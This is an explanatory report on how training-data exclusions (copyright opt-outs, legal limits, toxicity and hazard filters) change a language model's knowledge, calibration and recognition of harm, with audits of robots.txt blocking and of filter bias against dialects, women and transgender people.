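# How Leaving Data Out of Training Affects a Language Model's Values and Blind Spots

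## What gets left out of training data, and why

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It acquires its knowledge from trillions of words of text, most of them from the public web. Developers leave out some of the text they find there because its owner objects, some because a law or licence prevents its use, some because it is abusive, and some because it could help a person build a weapon. Any such decision is an exclusion, whatever the motive. An exclusion may affect what the finished model knows, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, how it judges moral questions, and whether it can still recognise harmful content.

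### From web pages to a model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the right token slightly more likely next time. Trillions of these steps produce a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't consistently answer questions. In post-training, developers teach it to do so by fine-tuning it on example conversations and then applying reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests during this later stage.

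The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes its raw material in unusual detail. Beam is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages, and deleting exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. The English documents, which the company processed separately from the rest, held about 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates, applying simple rules about form and scoring pages for quality reduced that to 9.7 trillion, less than a tenth. All of these cuts were made to reduce repetition or improve quality. Exclusions made for the reasons this report examines are therefore small adjustments within a process that already discards most of the web.

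Most exclusions happen before pretraining. Excluding data early is practical because methods for making a trained model forget something often leave part of the information behind or damage the model in other ways, as Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*.

### Four reasons to leave text out

Consent is the reason for leaving data out that website owners control most directly. A site can publish a small file, robots.txt, with instructions for crawlers, the programs that download pages in bulk. A growing number of sites use it to opt out of AI crawling. Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets, follows the instructions in place when it visits, so a page it collected in 2016 stays in the archive even if the owner objects in 2024. The developers of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, therefore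 applied opt-outs retroactively, deleting the pages of sites that block AI crawlers from every crawl since 2013 (*Apertus*, 2025). Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and lost 8% of its tokens.

The amount of data left out depends heavily on how a developer treats sites that have expressed no preference. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the model's successor, gives figures for MINT-1T, a collection that includes images. Keeping only material from domains in the project's robots.txt database would have discarded about 96% of the collection, while dropping only the sites known to object would remove about 2%.

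Developers leave some data out for legal reasons, which include copyright, licences, personal data and content that is illegal to possess. The Apertus 1.5 team left out datasets licensed only for noncommercial or research use, along with "share-alike" datasets, which require anyone who adapts them to pass on the same terms. It also removed personally identifiable information from the text. Reflection dropped source code with restrictive licences from Beam's corpus. Legal problems can also emerge after a dataset is released. Longpre and colleagues recount that LAION-5B, a widely used image collection, went offline after reports that it contained thousands of child sexual abuse images. Governments can also restrict subjects, as Chinese content rules do. To comply with any of these rules, developers need to know where a text came from, but Longpre and colleagues found that they routinely bundle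 datasets together without tracking sources or licences.

Toxicity means rude, hateful or abusive language, and in practice it usually means whatever an automatic classifier scores as such. Apertus 1.5's developers, for example, ran toxicity filters over text in several languages. Such filters also remove harmless writing, some of it by the groups that are targets of abuse.

Hazardous knowledge is the newest of the four concerns. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on what was left. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies the same idea to open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can try to train away its refusals, so developers have reason to keep it from learning the dangerous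 material in the first place. Such filtering is far from universal. Reflection removed pornographic and other "not safe for work" text from Beam's corpus, but left detection of specific harms for future training.

### What European law asks

In the European Union, a rightsholder's opt-out can be legally binding. A 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text, on works the miner can lawfully access. This permission does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work, which for online content must be done in a machine-readable form.

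The EU AI Act builds on that rule. Under the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting these reservations. Providers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from these two duties.

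According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary covers the datasets, the names of the crawlers, the top 10% of scraped domains, and how the provider removed illegal content. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The FAQ does not mention hazardous knowledge or text that is toxic but lawful. An outsider could therefore learn a lot about a model's training data from such a summary without learning of half the exclusions described above.

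A voluntary code of practice spells out the copyright policy. Signatories promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, not to get round paywalls, and to skip sites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. Those promises concern crawling, so the backdating in Apertus goes further. Signatories also promise to follow other machine-readable signals once the interested parties generally agree on them, but the signals were still unsettled in late 2026. The Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes that process as still under way. The Commission was also reviewing the copyright directive and finishing a study of a central registry of opt-outs based on digital fingerprints of works. *Copyright & AI* (Disruptive Competition Project, 2026) reports that a first workshop on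 the list of signals, in June, ended in disagreement and that the Commission delayed the second. The Project argues the technology industry's side and objects to the signals under discussion.

The courts had not settled much either. A Budapest court hearing a dispute between Google and a publisher, Like Company, asked the EU's Court of Justice how the mining exception applies to training. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court that the questions on training were hypothetical and so inadmissible, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 3 November 2026). Szpunar still discussed the questions at length. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, which had not yet ruled.

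On 30 October 2026, Kelley, an Anthropic employee, proposed in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* a way for a site to refuse all AI training with a few lines in robots.txt. The lines name the purpose being refused, so site owners would no longer have to list each crawler. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all committed to support the proposal by 2027. It has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets such standards, but Cooper expects that adoption by these four companies might make it the standard in practice. If that happens, opting out will become much easier, and measurements of what opt-outs remove will quickly become outdated.

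### How a filter decides

Developers can easily remove a website by deleting everything from its domain. To remove a kind of content, they have to judge billions of documents one at a time, which is too expensive with either human reviewers or a large model. They therefore start with the least expensive checks and then move to more expensive ones.

The filter that takes the least computation is a blocklist. Software searches every document for words on a list, which for hazardous biology might include the names of pathogens and laboratory techniques. The search is fast but ignores context, so a history of smallpox vaccination can match as easily as a protocol for growing the virus. The developer can delete every document that matches or send the matches to a classifier filter.

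A classifier is a small model that scores each document, say from 0 to 1, on how likely it is to be of the unwanted kind. It learns from labelled examples, and a large language model following written instructions now often does the labelling. For Beam's quality filter, Reflection had a strong model label several hundred thousand documents and then trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. The developer still has to choose a threshold score above which to remove text. Developers usually delete the whole document, which is called document filtering. Token filtering removes only the offending words, much as a developer might black out a telephone number.

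*Deep Ignorance* shows how much a filter's design affects what gets removed. Its "strong" filter uses only the blocklist, while its "weak" filter adds a classifier to restore documents that matched the blocklist by accident. In the last phase of pretraining, the strong filter removed 9.36% of documents and the weak filter removed 4.96%, so the classifier restored nearly half of the documents the blocklist had caught.

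Off-the-shelf filters can also fail badly on text they weren't designed for. Reflection applied a common set of quality rules, at their standard thresholds, to the mathematical, scientific and programming text it had chosen to keep. The rules would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in each field.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall describe a filter's mistakes. Precision is the share of removed documents that deserved removal, and it is low when the filter takes out too much. Recall is the share of documents deserving removal that the filter removed, and it is low when the filter leaves too much in.

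Take an invented collection of 10,000 documents, of which 100 are hazardous, and a classifier that the developer can set at three different thresholds:

| Remove if score is above | Documents removed | Hazardous | Harmless | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 160 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 600 | 95 | 505 | 16% | 95% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the filter removes few harmless documents but leaves in 40 hazardous ones. At 0.2, it leaves in only five hazardous documents but removes 505 harmless ones, about 5% of the harmless text. Those 505 are unlikely to be a random sample, because they scored above 0.2 by resembling the hazardous documents. They will tend to be textbooks on virology and reports on vaccine trials, and will rarely be recipes or football results. A loss that is negligible for the whole corpus can therefore be severe for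 one subject. This is one way a filter could give a model a blind spot, an area it handles badly without any sign that it does.

When the material a filter targets is rare, a larger share of what it removes is removed by mistake. One of Beam's filters detects scanned pages on which the transcription software got stuck repeating text. It wrongly flags only 0.06% of clean pages, but because clean pages vastly outnumber broken ones, its precision is 89.5% (with recall of 92.0%), so roughly one removed page in ten was fine. Spotting repetition is also much easier than telling a dangerous explanation from a useful one.

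### What an exclusion may change

Suppose a developer removes from the training data everything that discusses racist conspiracy theories. Most obviously, the model may be unable to explain where a particular theory came from. How it responds to that gap depends on its calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. It would become less confident on the missing subject, whereas a badly calibrated one would make up an origin story and present it as fact.

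A model's values, which are also separate, cover its moral judgements and its propensities, the ways it tends to behave. The developer presumably hoped that filtering would make the model less inclined to repeat the theories. It might, but ignorance of a theory's history does not guarantee that. Recognition is the ability to tell that a text or request is harmful. A moderator might ask the model to check a comment containing a coded phrase that only believers use. A model that has never met the phrase could approve the comment, even if the model itself behaves well. An experiment that measures one of the four does not measure the others, and an exclusion could improve one while damaging another.

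A developer's motive for leaving out data affects the model only by influencing which documents are removed. If one filter deletes documents out of respect for copyright and another deletes the same documents out of fear of bioweapons, the remaining training data is identical. But opt-outs remove whole sites, whatever topics they cover, and other sites usually cover the same topics. A hazard filter is meant to remove a particular subject wherever it appears, and succeeds only if little material on that subject remains.

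Fan and colleagues searched their data for passages of fifty consecutive tokens that matched pages from the *New York Times* website. After they applied the opt-outs, the share of documents containing such a match fell by about a quarter, from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. The mix of subjects barely changed, apart from somewhat less news and science and somewhat more personal blogging.

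Excluding text also gives the remaining text more weight if the training run stays the same length. Developers commonly repeat their better documents to fill out a run, a practice known as upsampling, and Beam was trained on each token an average of 1.73 times.

This complicates the experiments on exclusion, most of which remove a convenient proxy for the text that a law or court order would reach. To simulate every newspaper opting out, Fan and colleagues deleted the sites of 1,158 news publishers on an existing list, which they call a "proxy". Copies republished on other sites would remain, though a court order to drop one newspaper's articles might well cover them too. Honouring every robots.txt file still leaves a corpus full of copyrighted work whose owners have not objected. Toxicity studies remove text that a classifier scores highly, and *Deep Ignorance* in its strongest setting removes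 text that matches a list of words. Experiments that leave copies in will tend to understate the effect of full removal, while those whose crude filters also remove harmless related text will overstate what a model would lose with careful filtering.

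## Audits of consent and copyright exclusions: which sources disappear

To find out which sources opt-outs remove, researchers audit a list of websites by downloading each site's robots.txt file and counting how many sites disallow AI crawlers. The share ranges from under 1% to about 80%, mostly because the audits use very different lists.

### Large sites opt out far more than small ones

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large audit, *Consent in Crisis*, which covered 14,000 domains. They traced the text in three open training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, back to its source websites. They compared the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus with a random sample of domains that appear in all three. Of the top domains, 26.5% had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. Among the top 100, 38.4% had them.

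The rules covered a much smaller share of text than of domains, because a corpus also includes millions of minor sites that rarely have such rules. In April 2024 the rules covered 5–7% of all tokens in the three corpora, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Among the top domains they covered 20–33% of tokens, up from under 3% a year earlier. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, names that a site can list in robots.txt to refuse AI training.

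News publishers account for much of the restricted text. Half of the top 2,000 domains were news sites or periodicals, compared with about 5% of the random sample, where organisations' and personal sites made up 71%. By April 2024, nearly 45% of the news tokens in the top group were off limits, up from 3% a year earlier. A corpus that excludes restricted pages therefore has a smaller share of news, forums and social media, and a larger share of company pages and online shops. The corpus also gets older if a developer applies today's rules only to new crawls, because this keeps news from 2019 but loses news from 2025. Applying the rules to older crawls too, as the Apertus team did, removes both.

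These totals overstate what any one developer loses, because Longpre and colleagues counted a domain as restricted if it shut out at least one of seven organisations. In C4's top domains, restrictions covered 25.9% of tokens for OpenAI's crawlers, 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's. Some of the difference is accidental. About 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. A little-known developer could obey every instruction addressed to it and still collect most of the text.

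Many more sites restrict crawling or AI use in their terms of service. These restrictions apply to 43–53% of tokens in the three corpora. Most crawlers ignore terms of service because they are written for people. A corpus built to comply with them would be quite different from one built to comply with robots.txt.

Later counts also found more blocking among large sites than small ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited sites according to Chrome browser data. By September 2025, 10.6% of these sites blocked GPTBot completely, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. The rate was 4% for shopping sites, 9% for education and over 14% for news and entertainment.

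Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether opt-outs were stripping good educational writing from web data. They sampled successive releases of FineWeb, a large cleaned-up corpus of English web pages, and scored the text with the classifier that selects pages for FineWeb-Edu. The share that passed rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Even so, in a sample of FineWeb-Edu pages from popular sites, over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. Fan and colleagues lost a smaller share of FineWeb-Edu, but the 20% figure covers only popular sites and includes later opt-outs.

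### Who writes the opt-out

An opt-out should record a decision by the text's owner. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked who had made that decision. In October 2026, Lawenda crawled the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains recorded by Common Crawl and found about 3.4 million working sites. About 1.3% of them opted out, ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

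Lawenda then compared each site's robots.txt with the templates that website platforms and hosting companies write for their customers. Some platforms' templates disallow AI training by default, while others do so only if the owner turns that setting on. Lawenda classed a file as shared if it matched no template but was byte-for-byte identical to a file on another site. These shared files probably came from a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda classed all remaining files as individual.

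Platform defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15–20% of those in Poland, Hungary and Germany. Nearly all of the Czech and Slovak defaults come from Shoptet, which runs online shops for small retailers. In August or September 2026, it began adding a line to its customers' files that allows search and refuses AI training. Without that template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. In the other three countries, individual files were the largest group, although software had apparently generated many of those too.

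On the platforms where Lawenda could measure it, 60–95% of sites had a refusal in place when it was on by default. When owners had to turn it on themselves, as on Squarespace, at most 2.1% had done so.

Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", but a shopkeeper who has never opened the settings page hasn't refused anything, and on another platform would have "agreed" just as unknowingly. Whether a default legally counts as the rightsholder's own reservation is an open question, and the person who runs a site often doesn't own the rights to its content. Defaults matter for training data because they remove one kind of text in bulk, which in Shoptet's case is Czech and Slovak shop pages. Such pages could be a noticeable part of the available text in smaller languages, though Lawenda did not measure how much.

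Defaults matter less where no single platform dominates. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 18 of 569 startup websites blocked at least one training crawler, and none of those blocks came from a platform-managed section of the robots.txt file.

The lack of a robots.txt file is also poor evidence that a site's owner agrees to training. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once they knew what it was for. Yet even the Apertus team treated a missing robots.txt file as permission to train.

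Audits that take their list of sites from Common Crawl undercount opt-outs, because a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely gets onto that list. Slovakia publishes its full register of domains, so Lawenda could draw a random sample and measure the error. In that sample, 4.30% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The list had therefore missed about a third of the country's opt-outs. The missed sites are mostly absent from new Common Crawl data even before a developer filters it.

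### Reputable news leaves and misinformation stays

Opt-outs can tilt a corpus towards unreliable sources, because reputable news sites opt out more often than misinformation sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates outlets for accuracy and political slant. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while misinformation sites named fewer than one.

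The gap between reputable and misinformation sites in blocking AI crawlers grew quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler. That share reached half by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Over the whole period, the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. The rate is even higher among the biggest publishers. BuzzStream found that 79% of 100 leading US and UK news sites blocked at least one training crawler, according to Search Engine Journal.

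Using the same organisation's ratings, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual accuracy blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low accuracy. By political leaning, 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked it, as did 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. They also sorted about 15,000 domains by audience, using links shared by Twitter accounts that earlier researchers had matched to US voter records. On that measure, 18.5% of sites with a politically mixed audience blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly left-wing sites and 7.0% of strongly right-wing ones. Both measures show more blocking in the political centre than on either side, but only the outlet ratings show a large gap between left and right, so it is unclear whether opt-outs push training data to the right.

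Reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, so excluding the sites that block them could make a corpus less accurate. Suppose a developer has 900 pages from reputable news sites and 100 from misinformation sites, and drops every site that blocks at least one AI crawler. About 360 reputable pages (40% of 900) and 91 misinformation pages (90.9% of 100) remain. Misinformation rises from 10% of the collection to about 20% (91 of 451 pages).

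The exclusion multiplies the ratio of misinformation to reputable pages by 0.909/0.400, or about 2.3, whatever the starting mix. A collection that began with 1% misinformation would end with about 2.2%. The table repeats the calculation for developers who follow only the rules for one crawler, using the rates that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found in archived files from May 2025.

| Sites the developer drops | Reputable pages left | Misinformation pages left | Misinformation share |
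|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Those that block any AI crawler | 360 | 91 | 20% |
| Those that block GPTBot | 427 | 95 | 18% |
| Those that block Common Crawl's CCBot | 465 | 97 | 17% |

The 20% is best read as an upper bound. It would apply only if a developer obeyed rules addressed to everyone else's crawlers, which few would do. It also doesn't account for licences. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admitted OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others. Copies of articles survive on other sites, as Fan and colleagues found with the *New York Times*. Developers also filter for quality and can delete known misinformation sites.

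Some misinformation sites block crawlers without listing the block in robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested homepages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to block the request. For that crawler, the difference in access between the two groups is smaller than their robots.txt files suggest.

The 20% figure is a ceiling only if the collection's sites are roughly the same size, as the example assumes. Longpre and colleagues found that the domains with the most text are the most likely to opt out. If the large publishers hold most of the reputable pages, more than 60% of those pages would be lost.

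Real corpora have changed in the expected direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb tokens from outlets with high factual accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between the 2020 and 2025 releases, though they do not claim that opt-outs caused the fall. They also report growth in strongly partisan text, but its size is unclear because their figures are inconsistent. They give a relative rise of 12% between 2020 and 2025 in the results section, but rises of 55% on the left and 44% on the right between the periods before and after 2023 in the discussion.

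### What remains when only free text is allowed

Some developers avoid the question of opt-outs by using only text that is free to reuse, either because its copyright has expired or because its owner released it under an open licence. In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018), the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argued that fear of copyright claims drives developers towards data that is legally safe and easy to get, and that such data is often biased. Levendowski's examples included public-domain books, which carry the attitudes of the period that produced them.

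Corpora that developers have built since then support the point about age. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection whose American books date from before 1929, the cut-off for the US public domain in 2024. The collection also includes more than 130,000 English-language books from the Library of Congress and 42 million books and documents from a biodiversity library. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a collection with much more European material, some of it older. Its developers kept only pre-1884 titles from several national library sets, and its Luxembourg newspapers run from 1841 to 1879.

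The date is early because European copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death. A book published in 1883 by a 20-year-old who died in 1953 at 90 would have stayed in copyright until the end of 2023. A developer who doesn't know when each author died has to leave a wide margin.

Recent text in these collections comes from people and institutions that let others use their writing freely. US federal government works carry no copyright in the United States, and many scientists publish under open licences. Common Corpus has 281 billion tokens of open science. The modern text in such a corpus therefore tends to be official or technical, while much of the fiction and journalism is at least a century old. A model could learn about proteins from text written in the 2020s and about marriage from text written in the 1870s. Training experiments would be needed to show how this affects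 its moral judgement. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) notes that the overwhelming majority of books are still in copyright, and that developers want newer ones because old texts can reflect a very different culture.

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how offensive the old material is. They used the language model Llama 3.1 to rate two million passages from Common Corpus, where most texts date from the 18th and 19th centuries. Each passage got a score from 0 to 3 for violence and for each of four kinds of prejudice: racial or national, sexual, religious, and against disabled people. Generally, fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0 for any one kind of prejudice. Violence scores were higher, partly because the model flagged almost any description of a violent event.

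Those figures are lower than one might expect from 19th-century newspapers and should be treated with some caution. The instructions set a high bar for the top score, and the researchers had only 15 human-labelled passages to check the model against. A modern model may also miss prejudice expressed in unfamiliar wording.

Ordinary toxicity filters do badly on this text. A classifier trained on modern web pages gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or harmless uses of words such as "fear" and "army". Blocklists have a similar problem. In one set of historical newspapers, the word "bitch" appeared often but always meant a female dog or other animal. Scanning errors add to these problems.

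Freely usable text is also too scarce for a developer to discard much of it, so Arnett and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama's toxicity ratings and used it to sort the corpus. They left most passages unchanged, attached a warning to mildly toxic ones, and had a language model rewrite the most toxic. This keeps the passages in the corpus, but a rewritten passage from the 1870s no longer shows what people thought then.

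### From an audit to a model

An audit describes what a developer may collect, which can differ from what a model is trained on. Crawlers may ignore robots.txt. When Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on their own websites, most large AI companies' crawlers followed it, but ByteDance's did not. A developer may also buy content its crawler did not collect, or upsample the remaining news to compensate. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues had no access to the training sets of commercial models, so they could not say whether any site they studied was in one.

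Even a complete list of the missing sources would not be enough to determine the effect on a model, because that effect also depends on how well the remaining sites cover the same events. To measure it, researchers have to train one model with the excluded text and another without it, as Fan and colleagues did in their study of what they call the data compliance gap.

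## Audits of toxicity filters: whose words are removed

Toxicity filters remove text according to its wording, unlike opt-outs, which remove it according to who published it. Since 2021, several groups of researchers have run publicly available filters over web text to see what the filters remove besides abuse. They found that the filters remove a lot of harmless writing about women and about gay and transgender people. The filters also remove a lot of text that resembles African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak.

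### The word list behind C4

The developers of the C4 training corpus deleted every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words. The list's compilers had made it to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. In a sample of the removed documents, only 31% belonged to clusters that were mainly sexual. Other clusters concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

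The 42% is less certain than it looks, because software identified the dialects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same dialect classifier and found that the list cut the number of African American English documents from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the whole corpus shrank by about 8%. But when native speakers read a sample of these documents, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half, even where the classifier was most confident. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The list does remove African American English, but part of the measured loss is text that the classifier mislabeled.

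The list also partly worked as its users intended. Deas and colleagues' annotators found that offensive and stereotyped text was less common in the filtered corpus than in the unfiltered one. But they judged 28.9% of the remaining dialect text to be inappropriate for a language model to produce. Often the filter had missed this text because the writer had respelled a listed word or replaced letters with asterisks.

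### Why filters remove harmless text

A word list ignores context, so "sex" matches medical advice and census tables as well as pornography. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) searched web pages for a list of hate terms and found that the five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white".

A classifier can take context into account, but it learns from people's judgements and copies their mistakes. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of error. Paid annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Minorities are also frequent targets of abuse, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in comments that annotators correctly labelled toxic. If 60 of the 100 training comments containing "Muslim" are abusive, a simple classifier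 learns to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse, and gives a higher toxicity score to a notice about mosque opening hours that contains it.

Xu and colleagues measured how this affects a model that developers "detoxify" with such labels. They used perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method, which steers the model away from toxic wording as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The method changes a trained model's output, not its pretraining data, so the result is evidence more about the labels than about filtering.

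### How much the filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports in which developers describe their models, and grouped the methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining into eight types. These include word lists, toxicity classifiers, lists of banned sites, and quality filters that keep pages resembling a trusted source. Recent reports tend to give less detail than those from a few years ago. Google's report on Gemma describes its harm filters only as "heuristics and model-based classifiers", and Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harmful text in the report on DeepSeek-V3. Audits therefore test public filters, which may not be the ones used for the best-known models.

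The researchers then tested seven filters on English pages that Common Crawl collected in August 2024. In each of five samples, they found about 128,000 mentions of named people whose gender and origin they could look up in Wikidata, a public database. They classified people as Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes African Americans. The table converts their removal rates into the number of mentions left out of every 1,000.

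| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list (used for C4) | 977 | 958 | 984 | 970 |
| Hatebase word list | 996 | 995 | 994 | 991 |
| Perspective API (toxicity classifier) | 999 | 999 | 999 | 999 |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 998 | 991 | 998 | 995 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 997 | 991 | 997 | 993 |
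| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 849 | 873 | 828 | 888 |
| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 554 | 669 | 574 | 666 |

Most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that removing harmful text makes vulnerable groups less visible in training data, and filtering image collections has had a similar effect on women. In this experiment, though, the effect on the balance between women and men is small. Women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, the harshest of the five. The quality filter based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, changes the balance far more, raising women's share to 24.7%.

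An average can hide a large loss in one subject. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Among post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five occupations. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad. The experiment covers only people notable enough for Wikidata, so it provides little evidence about how filters treat ordinary people's writing. It also counts removed sentences, while C4's developers deleted a whole page for a single match, which removes much more text.

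### Transgender people and women in flagged text

A second audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a finished chatbot's inputs and outputs. The test sentences mentioned people's gender or region of origin. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of mentions of transgender people and 48.5% of mentions of cisgender people (those who aren't transgender). The next table shows how many sentences out of 1,000 each system would let through.

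| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 515 | 232 | 527 | 386 |
| Hatebase word list | 943 | 965 | 940 | 940 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 770 | 795 | 765 | 745 |
| HateBERT (hate speech classifier) | 999 | 999 | 999 | 998 |
| Llama-Guard (Meta guardrail) | 785 | 619 | 806 | 699 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 670 | 519 | 687 | 567 |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba guardrail) | 564 | 317 | 579 | 435 |

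Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates do not mean that the list removes three quarters of all web text about transgender people. Across all mentions of named people, the same list removed only 2–4%.

Choosing sentences this way also makes the gap between groups hard to interpret. Suppose the Shutterstock list flags 20 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 20 of 1,000 about cisgender people. If the other filters flag 6 more transgender sentences and 21 more cisgender ones, the list accounts for 20 of 26 flagged transgender sentences (77%) and 20 of 41 flagged cisgender ones (49%). Those are almost exactly the audit's figures, even though the list flags both groups at the same rate. The published rates also don't quite fit the description of the sample. If every sentence had been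 flagged at least once, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so the comparison probably includes some unflagged sentences.

The audit does show that flagged text about transgender people matches sexual vocabulary unusually often. Some is presumably pornography and some is about health, relationships or politics, but the list flags all of it. The same explanation may apply to the audit's most extreme result. The list flagged 99.3% of Central American mentions and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Rates so close to 100% suggest many of the sentences came from similar pages, perhaps sexual advertising.

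### Filters, guardrails and people disagree

Different filters often remove different text. Of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, profanity-check flagged only 35.8%. The later audit measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two filters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60, but Llama-Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The Shutterstock word list agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard more than Llama-Guard did, at about 0.50. An old word list applied before pretraining and a modern guardrail applied when people use the model can therefore suppress much of the same text.

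Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students, a man and a woman, whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a drag queen character as a stand-in for the late activist Sylvia Rivera. Another, which Dolma's classifier flagged, explains how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

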